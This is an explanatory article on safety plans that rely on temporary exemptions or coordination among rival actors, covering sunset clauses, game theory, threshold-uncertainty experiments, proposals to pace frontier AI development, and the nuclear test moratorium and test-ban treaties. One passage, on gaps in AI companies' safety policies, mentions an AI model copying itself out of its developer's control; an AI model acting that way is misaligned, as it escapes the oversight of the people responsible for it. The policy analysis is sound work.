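# Safety plans that depend on temporary exemptions or on several actors coordinating: how they fail and how to make them robust

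## What it means for a safety plan to depend on an exemption or on coordination

A safety plan is a set of actions meant to keep a dangerous technology or activity from doing serious harm. Every such plan rests on assumptions, and an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan. Two load-bearing assumptions appear in many fields. One is that a temporary legal exemption will last as long as the plan depends on it. The other is that several companies or states will keep acting together, although each could stop. Governments have relied on one or both to halt nuclear tests, phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and make railways safer, with mixed results.

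In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026). A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, so the idea needs coordination. It may also need an exemption, because antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, including by limiting output or development.

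### Exemptions, sunsets and defaults

A temporary exemption, or waiver, is time-limited permission to do what a rule forbids or not to do what it requires. These two kinds of exemption have opposite effects on safety when they lapse. A *permissive exemption* makes a safety activity lawful, such as rival firms sharing data about attacks on their systems. Once it lapses, the firms have to stop, and the protection is gone. A *relaxing exemption* suspends a safety duty, as when a legislature gives an industry three more years to install protective equipment. Safety improves when this kind lapses, because the duty then takes effect, and each extension delays that protection.

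The CARES Act, the American pandemic relief law of March 2020, had provisions close to both types. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) lists them among the law's many temporary changes. One provision shielded volunteer health workers from negligence suits when they treated COVID-19 patients. This resembles a permissive exemption, although volunteering was already lawful and the fear of lawsuits had only discouraged people. Another allowed waivers of the in-person examinations required for home dialysis patients, which is a straightforward relaxing exemption.

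Exemptions usually end through a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or permission on a set date unless somebody renews it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default, meaning what happens if nobody acts. A permanent law stays in force, while a temporary one ends on its set date.

A deadlocked legislature therefore threatens a permissive exemption, because the old prohibition returns when the deadline passes. With a relaxing exemption, the same deadlock protects the public, because the suspended duty returns automatically. The main threat to that duty is a well-organised industry that wins an extension.

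Even prominent temporary laws may lapse or be renewed. The American ban on certain assault weapons, enacted in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent. At about the same time, Congress extended the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, by three months and then renewed most of them in March 2006. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models such decisions. In its model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators find the underlying permanent policy, which would return at expiry, acceptable, and not on the temporary policy itself. If the model is right, a planner who relies on a permissive exemption learns little from its popularity and more from knowing who would accept its end.

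*After the sunset* argues that some effects of a temporary law can outlast it, because the law also influences behaviour that does not depend on enforcement. This is some reassurance where people have formed safer habits under a temporary law, but much less for permissive exemptions, because firms used to sharing data still break the law if they continue after the permission ends.

### Why planners accept an expiry date

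Planners usually accept the risk of expiry to win consent. Opponents of a measure give way more easily when they know that it will end and that they will get another chance to fight it. According to Gersen, a temporary law almost certainly takes less political effort to enact than a permanent one, but part of the effort moves to the renewal date. The total effort may be higher or lower, depending on how long the first term runs, how heavily legislators discount the future and how much work it takes to defend a permanent law against repeal.

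The evidence that time limits make consent easier to win is less clear than the theory. In a random sample of 1,025 bills from the American Congress of 2007–2009, Fagan and Bilgel, as summarised by Underhill and Ayres, found that 13 per cent of bills with a time limit passed, compared with 5 per cent of permanent ones. But bills with time limits may differ from other bills in ways that help them pass, and the study's causal estimate comes from a statistical model built on the assumption that time limits make bills easier to enact.

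Underhill and Ayres tested whether a sunset clause itself changes support for a law. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law with no sunset, an ordinary sunset, or a conditional one that depended on an evaluation of the law's effects. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were ordinary adults reading short descriptions of health policy, and legislators who trade votes may behave differently. Still, a planner shouldn't count on an expiry date to win over every sort of opponent.

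Temporary laws are also attractive because they force a review. Alexander Hamilton defended the American constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that Congress would have to debate the need for an army, and vote on it in public, at least that often. Gersen extends this into an argument for deciding in stages. Legislators know more by the second vote, so a temporary law limits the damage from an early mistake. This helps most when a risk is new, because the public often overestimates a danger it has just noticed and presses for immediate action. A temporary law lets the legislature act at once and put off the long-term commitment until the alarm has died down. Repeated votes also give lobbyists a reason to tell the truth, since legislators can punish them at the next vote for a false claim.

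Gersen concedes that the benefit shrinks if legislators give a law little attention because it is temporary. Kysar (2011) goes further and denies that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarizes newer evidence from the American states and takes a position between theirs: sunsets work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice, and otherwise the date becomes symbolic.

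The review has force only if the exemption might really end, but a safety plan that needs a permissive exemption fails if it ends. Planners who accept a sunset to get their measure through will have to win every future vote on renewing it.

### The arithmetic of many conditions

A simple formula shows how fast such conditions add up. Suppose that a plan needs *n* actors to keep a commitment and that each keeps it, for the life of the plan, with probability *p*. Suppose also that the plan needs *k* renewals of an exemption and that each passes with probability *r*. If all these events are independent, and the plan fails as soon as one condition fails, it holds with probability

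pⁿ × rᵏ

Suppose a plan depends on five actors, each of whom stays with probability 0.9, and on four renewals, each of which passes with probability 0.8. If these conditions are independent, the actors all stay with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, the renewals all pass with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41, and the plan holds with probability 0.24, though none of the nine conditions looks alarming by itself. For the whole plan to hold with probability 0.9, each condition would have to hold with a probability of almost 0.99. Removing conditions helps more. With one renewal instead of four, the plan's probability of holding rises from 0.24 to 0.47.

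With a relaxing exemption, the risk is that renewals succeed, because each one keeps the duty suspended. If every request for more time succeeds with probability 0.8, the duty is still suspended after four deadlines with probability 0.41, and the industry wins an average of four extensions before one fails.

The weak point of the formula is its assumption that failures are independent. Companies share investors, customers and governments, and they watch one another. If we know only that each actor holds with probability 0.9 and each renewal with probability 0.8, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, depending on how the failures are correlated. The table shows three cases for the five actors alone. In the "shared shock" case, all five stay in ordinary times, which have a probability of 0.8, and each stays with probability 0.5 in a crisis, so each actor's overall probability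 of staying is still 0.9. In the "chain exit" case, each actor independently has a 0.1 chance of wanting to leave, and one departure makes everyone else leave.

| How failures are linked | All five stay | At least three stay | Average share that stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Shared shock | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chain exit | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

A shared shock makes it more likely that all five actors stay than if each left independently, because exits are concentrated in bad times. But it also raises the chance that fewer than three remain from about 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Chain exit doesn't change the chance that all five stay. However, if any actor leaves, none remain, whereas independent exits usually leave four.

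When one company leaves a coordinated plan, the damage depends on how much protection the remaining companies can provide. A plan degrades gracefully if it loses protection in steps as conditions fail, instead of all at once. A plan involving five careful companies can do this if four would still do most of the good of five, and if those four stay when the fifth leaves. But if the cooperation is lawful only because of a permissive exemption, the exemption's lapse ends it for all five at once, even if they all want to continue.

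Some experimental evidence suggests that defection, an actor's departure from what the others agreed or expected, spreads. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. An Unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback. The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent having just made one, which was associated with roughly 1.8 times the odds in the fullest regression. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, done after the preregistered hypotheses about the level of risk and personal attitudes to risk found no support. They are a reason to expect defection to spread among rivals,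 but a poor basis for estimating how much.

### Two games, and what a promise is worth in each

The formula treats *p* as given, but game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain where *p* comes from. Two games cover most of the argument about promises among rivals. In both tables below, two companies, A and B, have promised to hold back, and each must decide whether to keep its promise. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the numbers within each table matters.

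The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B keeps the promise | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the promise, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by keeping it. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by keeping it. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 2 when each could have had 3. The promise doesn't change this, because A gains by breaking it even when A is certain that B will keep it. Enforcement can change the outcome, because any penalty on defectors larger than one unit in this table makes keeping the promise the better choice, whatever the other company does.

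Repetition can sometimes replace the penalty. Suppose each company keeps its promise until the other breaks it, then defects forever after. A defector gains one unit now and loses one unit in every later round. Let δ be the weight a company puts on the next round relative to this one. The promise holds if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, so δ must be at least 0.5. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reviews the general results and adds that, in practice, players must be patient enough and the others must detect and punish defections well enough.

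Expiry dates can lower δ, because δ includes the chance that there will be a next round. If the arrangement must be renewed each round and the renewal passes with probability 0.8, δ cannot exceed 0.8, and a moderately impatient company's δ may drop below 0.5. A final date that everyone knows is worse. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both companies defect in it. They then have no future cooperation to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In theory, an exemption that everyone expects to end for good can therefore undo cooperation well before its last day.

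The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, changes the order of the payoffs:

| | B keeps the promise | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by keeping the promise if B keeps it, and by defecting if B defects. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. With these numbers, A should keep the promise if A thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to keep it. An unenforced promise can hold here because it makes each side more confident that the other will keep it, and neither gains by breaking it if the other keeps it. A conditional commitment, which binds only if others do a stated thing, suits this game well.

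Assurance is harder with more participants. Suppose each of five companies benefits from holding back only if all the others do too, and will stay only if it thinks the probability of that is at least 50%. It then needs to be about 84% confident in each of the other four. If it is 90% confident in each, the joint probability is 66% and the agreement holds. If it is 80% confident, the joint probability is 41% and every company leaves. A modest loss of confidence is therefore enough to end the agreement, and one public departure reduces the probability to zero. The assurance game can thus produce the chain exit in the earlier table without anyone acting foolishly or in bad faith.

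The payoffs determine which game frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, are playing. Dasdan argues that AI development has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs meet the stated inequalities, and notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis had analysed arms races in both forms. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing towards artificial general intelligence is each side's best choice. It argues that the view's proponents overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

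Fudenberg and Koh make the answer depend on how dangerous the technology is. In their model two profit-maximising firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from a full stop to a flat-out race. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently, and the risk grows with the distance. Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current state of the race:

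- At low risk, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a lasting joint slowdown.
- At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in the assurance game.
- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Faster progress in safety research favours pacing, but it never eliminates the racing equilibrium, even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm at full speed. Secrecy works against pacing because, if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, a defector builds a larger lead before its rival can respond.

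So enforcement is not always necessary, and the model shows roughly when it is. In the model, both firms understand the risk correctly, but real companies disagree about how large the danger is and where it begins. Experiments suggest that doubt about where it begins does great damage to coordination.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The cleanest evidence comes from threshold public-goods games, in which players contribute their own money to something that benefits the whole group, and everyone loses money if the total falls below a set level. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran one with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1.00 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than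 the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

Each of the four treatments had ten groups. In the first, the threshold was exactly 150 chips, and eight groups reached it. In the second, the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups reached it. In the other two, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, with the loss fixed in one and uncertain in the other. All 20 of these groups suffered the loss. Sixteen had contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Average contributions were above 150 chips when the threshold was known and below 80 when it was uncertain.

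With a known threshold, 98 per cent of students contributed at least what they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets than the other groups had, but at least three quarters of them gave less than they had pledged. In each of the two failures in the first treatment, a single student fell far short of the pledge. The product formula explains these failures, since ten players who are each 98 per cent reliable all deliver only about 82 per cent of the time.

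Uncertainty about the threshold does this damage because it lowers the value of one more chip to the player who pays for it. With a known threshold, a player whose group stands exactly at 150 chips would save less than a euro by withholding one and lose €15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one chip reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15, but the chip costs €0.95 after the small payback, so every player would rather let someone else buy it. The assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, even though the players and the potential loss are the same.

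The calculation also predicts where the change should occur. An expensive chip is worth buying only if €15 divided by the width of the range is at least €0.95, so the range must be no wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five widths with 100 students for each.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who kept their pledge |
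|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break comes where the theory puts it, between a range of 10 and a range of 20. (The results in the top and bottom rows match those of 2012 exactly, so the two papers probably share those sessions and should not count as fully separate evidence.)

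A later experiment suggests that when people interact repeatedly, uncertainty about the threshold leads to frequent failure rather than collapse. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, objected that real negotiators meet repeatedly and can see what the others have done. They had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Measured against a threshold of $120, 90 per cent of the groups succeeded when they knew the figure, and 30 per cent when they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. With a warning halfway through that narrowed the range to within 10 per cent of the expected value, 70 per cent succeeded, though with ten groups per treatment the improvement was not statistically significant. A vaguer warning, to within 30 per cent, made almost no difference.

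Barrett and Dannenberg take the results to apply wherever a group must stay clear of a dangerous threshold, and their examples include space debris and antibiotic resistance. The students were never told that the game was about the climate, and the mechanism needs only a private cost and a shared loss, so it could also operate among firms and states. But the set-up was artificial. The players were equal and anonymous, had tens of euros at stake, and could not punish anyone. States can change the payoffs, and Barrett and Dannenberg recommend devices such as trade restrictions against countries that stay out of a treaty. Firms answer to regulators and courts.

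In other ways AI is the harder case. The students knew the odds, whereas nobody has a probability distribution for the capability at which an AI system becomes catastrophically dangerous, or even an agreed unit for measuring it. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that groups did particularly badly when they did not know the distribution, though *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other studies detect no significant difference. People can also use misinformation to create doubt about a threshold, which *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) considers arguably more pressing than natural uncertainty. The finding that uncertainty about the size of the loss does no harm comes from an experiment in which the loss was never smaller than €10, so it does not apply to an actor who doubts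 that there is any catastrophe to avoid.

The exact success rates should not be expected to hold outside the laboratory, but the direction of the effect probably does. A promise to stop "before it becomes dangerous" lets each company decide that the danger is still some way off. A shared, observable stopping point leaves much less room for that judgment, even if the point chosen is somewhat arbitrary.

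### Planning for the failure of prevention

If joint conditions fail as often as the arithmetic suggests, a plan should include a response for when they do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that the AI industry's plans mostly do not. It examines the policies in which frontier AI companies name the capability levels that will trigger stricter safeguards. Mengesha credits these policies with clear internal triggers and firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required protection. But they concentrate on prevention, through tests, release gates and limits on use, and say little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed.

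Mengesha's economic explanation is that being ready for a crisis benefits the whole of society, while the costs fall on whoever must slow down, narrow a release or pay for standby capacity. A company that publishes exactly what it would do also gives up room to bargain with regulators and competitors. Badly set triggers cause further problems, since false alarms make the standard less credible and increase pressure to loosen it. Other dangerous fields have had to prepare anyway. Nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents, and the International Health Regulations oblige states to report certain outbreaks within set times, so that nobody has to negotiate what an alarm means during an emergency.

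Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when the "location or consequences" of a catastrophic threshold are uncertain, but Barrett and Dannenberg found a collapse only when the location was uncertain. This correction, if anything, strengthens the practical point. To coordinate, companies need to agree on what counts as the signal to act, but not on how bad a disaster would be.

The remedy is more open to dispute. Mengesha wants companies, infrastructure operators and regulators to share their "if-then" reasoning in advance through a public registry of planned responses, and thinks this transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially without legal commitment. That is plausible in an assurance game, where each party mainly lacks confidence in the others. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company can believe its rival's plan and still do better by defecting, so disclosure would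 help only to the extent that it exposed defection sooner. Mengesha accepts that no mechanism can guarantee compliance without enforcement, but argues that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later.

The diagnosis does not depend on that remedy. It rests on a literature survey and analogies with other industries, without a systematic count of what each policy contains, but the gaps Mengesha identifies are concrete. For example, Mengesha finds that current policies have no explicit trigger or response protocol for an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's control and then fails to improve itself further. In that case, nobody could tell how serious the situation was. A fallback plan, meaning actions chosen in advance in case a stated condition fails, would settle who tells whom and who stops what. Without one, the companies and agencies involved would first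 discuss this during the emergency.

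## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 and the test-ban treaty

From November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exploded no nuclear weapons. No treaty bound them, and each had promised only to refrain from testing as long as the others did. The halt ended with a burst of Soviet tests for which the other two were not ready. Of the two treaties later written to replace it, one has been in force since 1963 but covers only some tests, and the other covers all tests but has never entered into force.

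### From a one-year promise to no promise at all

Between 1953 and 1958 the three countries carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere, and people around the world grew afraid of fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosions. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a later American study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

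At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests unilaterally, which put pressure on the United States to respond. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether a test ban could be verified. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts would detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower committed the United States to suspending tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

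All three countries hurried through last tests in September and October. The talks opened on 31 October, and a week later Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that Soviet tests were still going on. On a strict reading, these tests released the United States from its promise almost at once. The United States still refrained from testing, and the Soviet tests soon stopped.

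As the one-year halt neared its end, the United States extended it by two months, to 31 December 1959, to give the negotiators more time. Britain did the same, and Time reported that the Soviet Union then promised not to resume testing until another country did. Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, opposed another fixed term. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, he favoured privately continuing the halt week by week while publicly reserving the right to test. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said that the moratorium would expire and the United States would consider itself free to test, but would announce any resumption in advance. Weapons research would continue in the laboratories.

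The American promise lapsed on schedule, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union resumed testing for another 20 months. Testing was now allowed by default, but whichever country tested first would be blamed for ending the halt. The prospect of that blame restrained testing, as the one-year term had before.

The arrangement also survived a test by a country outside it. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, and none of the three countries in the arrangement responded with tests of their own. By that spring they were close to a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a moratorium on the small ones. They still had to settle how many inspections each country would accept and how long the moratorium would last. Then, on 1 May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hope of a deal at that month's Paris summit disappeared.

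The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin. Six days later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, explained the decision to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. According to the Soviet *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), Khrushchev complained that France had kept testing without much protest, that Western inspection plans amounted to espionage, and that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than its rivals. He also blamed the West for refusing a German peace treaty.

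These reasons deserve some suspicion. The Soviet Union had threatened in May 1961 to resume testing if France continued, but the American negotiator Charles Stelle pointed out in September that France had not tested since that threat. Khrushchev assured Nehru that the biggest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons, but within two months the Soviet Union exploded one that the American government put at 58 megatons. The complaint about numbers is more convincing, because a halt preserves whatever lead exists when it begins, and the country that is behind has the most to gain by ending it.

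### What each side had ready

American officials believed that the Soviet Union had prepared for months while its diplomats negotiated. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records that in November the intelligence official Herbert Scoville estimated that Soviet logistical work had begun in the spring and the heavy build-up in the Arctic in July. He thought it obvious that design work had gone on vigorously since 1958. These are American estimates, not evidence from Soviet archives, but the Soviet Union could hardly have improvised almost fifty tests in about two months.

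The United States had kept designing weapons too, as Eisenhower had said it would. But Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that by late 1961 American laboratories had done about as much as they could with the data from their 1958 tests. They had also done less to prepare the test sites. In April 1961 the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked to install cables and instruments in Nevada so that it would be ready to resume testing. The commission refused in May because the matter was too sensitive.

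The difference affected how fast each country could test. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in mid-September. Atmospheric tests took far longer. Kennedy ordered preparations in November and, in March 1962, authorised a series to begin in late April, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. Underground tests could not replace atmospheric ones. Seaborg doubted that the usual method of drilling deep holes would work for explosions much above 20 kilotons, and in one case retrieving an adequate sample took almost two months of digging.

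Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, told colleagues in October 1961 that they should have asked six or eight months earlier for authority to prepare for testing. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of that meeting also records Seaborg's objection that any further preparations would become public, which would be "tantamount to resuming testing". Because the Soviet Union could prepare in secret and the United States could not, the moratorium left the United States with the weaker fallback plan. In November, officials discussed whether the draft treaty could forbid preparations, but found no provision they could add that would do so.

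In his address to the nation *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy vowed never again to offer an uninspected moratorium. He also rejected the remedy of pausing while staying ready to test, arguing that nobody can keep first-rate scientists working on an experiment that may never take place. This is a serious objection to any fallback plan that relies on idle experts. But he made it in a speech justifying new tests, and he later softened his position in practice. In January 1963 he postponed underground tests during negotiations and said that the country was maintaining its readiness to resume "at any time" (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). It may be easier to stay ready for a few months after a year of testing than for three years without any.

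The Soviet series damaged the testing halt more than it changed the military balance. McNamara thought in October that the United States would still be ahead if atmospheric testing stopped that day, and Kennedy told the public in March that the tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority, though Seaborg thought it had caught up with the United States, and perhaps passed it, in some areas of thermonuclear weapons. But both superpowers were testing again, and together they exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as the three countries had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the moratorium. The Soviet departure also led Britain to resume testing, though Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found great reluctance within the British government and no strong lobbying from its military or atomic scientists.

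### Why the 1963 treaty lasted

After 1961, the United States would not accept a ban on all tests without inspections. It first asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory, to sample the seismic events that instruments could not identify. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, while Khrushchev offered two or three. They never agreed on a number. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

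The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. Each country could detect these with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Its duration is unlimited, so it needs no renewal, though a party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. To take effect, it needed ratification only by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and all three had ratified it by October. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward, but their refusal could not block the treaty.

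The treaty probably lasted more because of its narrow scope than because of its unlimited term. A superpower could still improve its weapons by testing underground, though at greater expense, so it had little reason to break the treaty. The underground option also helped win over potential opponents. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on conditions that included continued testing and better monitoring. The Soviet weapons scientist Adamskii later recalled that colleagues worried about fallout had pressed their government for a ban that exempted underground tests.

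Underground explosions sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty prohibits. Documents that the National Security Archive (2013) published show that the two superpowers tacitly agreed to keep their disputes about these small breaches out of public view. That protected the treaty, but it kept information about the leaks from people who might have wanted it.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, which Burr and Montford consider a significant public health success. It did not slow the arms race, and it even helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. As a safety plan, it worked against fallout, partly because it gave up on the larger aim.

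### A veto for each of 44 states

After the Cold War, states returned to the larger aim with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans every nuclear explosion. Its duration is also unlimited, and Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, notes that a party must give six months' notice to withdraw. But the treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors.

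| | 1958 moratorium | 1963 treaty | 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests covered | All | Atmosphere, under water, outer space | All |
| Term | One year, then two months, then none | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Checks | National instruments | National instruments | Global monitoring network, plus on-site inspections once in force |
| Ratifications needed | No treaty | 3 named states | 44 named states |

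The rule ensures that a state that ratifies early isn't bound while a rival remains free, which removes the main risk of moving first in an assurance game. But it gives each of the 44 states a veto, including any that wants to keep testing. Even if each state independently had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would be only 41 per cent.

Thirty years later, the treaty has near-universal support but still has no legal force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it on 7 July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Nine of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect have not done so. Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists them as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have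 not signed it either.

Russia joined this list in November 2023, when it withdrew its 2000 ratification, saying it wanted to match the position of the United States, which signed the treaty in 1996 but whose Senate rejected it in 1999. Eight other missing ratifications already blocked the treaty, so Russia's withdrawal could not delay it further, and Russia could send a hostile signal while giving up little.

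A lower ratification threshold, like the one in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, would have brought the treaty into force long ago, but the treaty still would not have bound the states that matter most. Inspectors, for example, could visit a site in China only if China had ratified.

### What keeps countries from testing now

The treaty has not entered into force, but regular testing has not resumed. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Since then, according to Hall, only India and Pakistan (briefly in 1998) and North Korea (between 2006 and 2017) have tested. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, fewer than a dozen of them since the treaty was adopted. Restraint therefore does not seem to depend on the treaty entering into force.

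Self-interest partly explains this restraint. Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45, so China would probably learn more from another round. American laboratories can also study weapons without nuclear explosions. The United States is therefore better off if no country tests than if they all do, and any lead it gained by testing first would probably be short. China has less incentive to hold back. One expert told NPR, in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), that China might want to develop low-yield weapons or test new designs.

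The risk of detection also discourages testing. The 1996 treaty's monitoring network already operates provisionally, with 307 of its planned 337 facilities certified. A state that resumed testing at ordinary yields would almost certainly get caught and have to justify itself to nearly every other government. The Soviet Union tested openly in 1961 and faced worldwide protest, so publicity alone can't be enough to prevent testing. It probably deters more today because the established nuclear powers have less to learn from testing than they did then. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the end of the Cold War, better simulation and the treaty, because all three arrived at about the same time.

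The restraint on testing has been under its greatest strain in decades since October 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the order was ambiguous, since a different department tests the weapons, and some people thought Trump meant missiles. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said that the United States would return to testing but gave no date. ARY News' *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* quotes Yeaw as ruling out huge atmospheric explosions and naming China and Russia as the standard to match.

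The American case rests largely on an alleged Chinese test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. The public evidence, according to New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, is a seismic signal of magnitude 2.76, which would correspond to a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons if it took place in solid rock. American officials say that China muffled the blast in a large cavity, so the yield could have been higher. China denies the allegation. As late as April 2025, according to the Hoover Institution, the State Department's compliance report had identified no new problems with the testing moratoria. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech from 9 October, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball calls the seismic data inconclusive and adds that no state is openly violating the treaty. By then Trump had still not carried out the threat.

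Restraint has survived without the test-ban treaty's legal force, but the missing ratifications make an accusation of secret testing much harder to settle. The nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree that the test ban forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. But the monitoring network cannot reliably identify the smallest of these explosions, and nobody can send inspectors at short notice until the test-ban treaty takes force. In 1961, too, each side had to guess at what the other was doing because they had no agreed way to inspect.

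Governments are now looking for partial substitutes for inspections. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 1 October that the United States had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to detect muffled nuclear tests. Five days later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. If those visits included test sites, they could partly replace inspections without waiting for nine ratifications. Arms control groups had proposed voluntary measures at test sites in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature.

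## Pauses in risky virus research, 2012 to 2026

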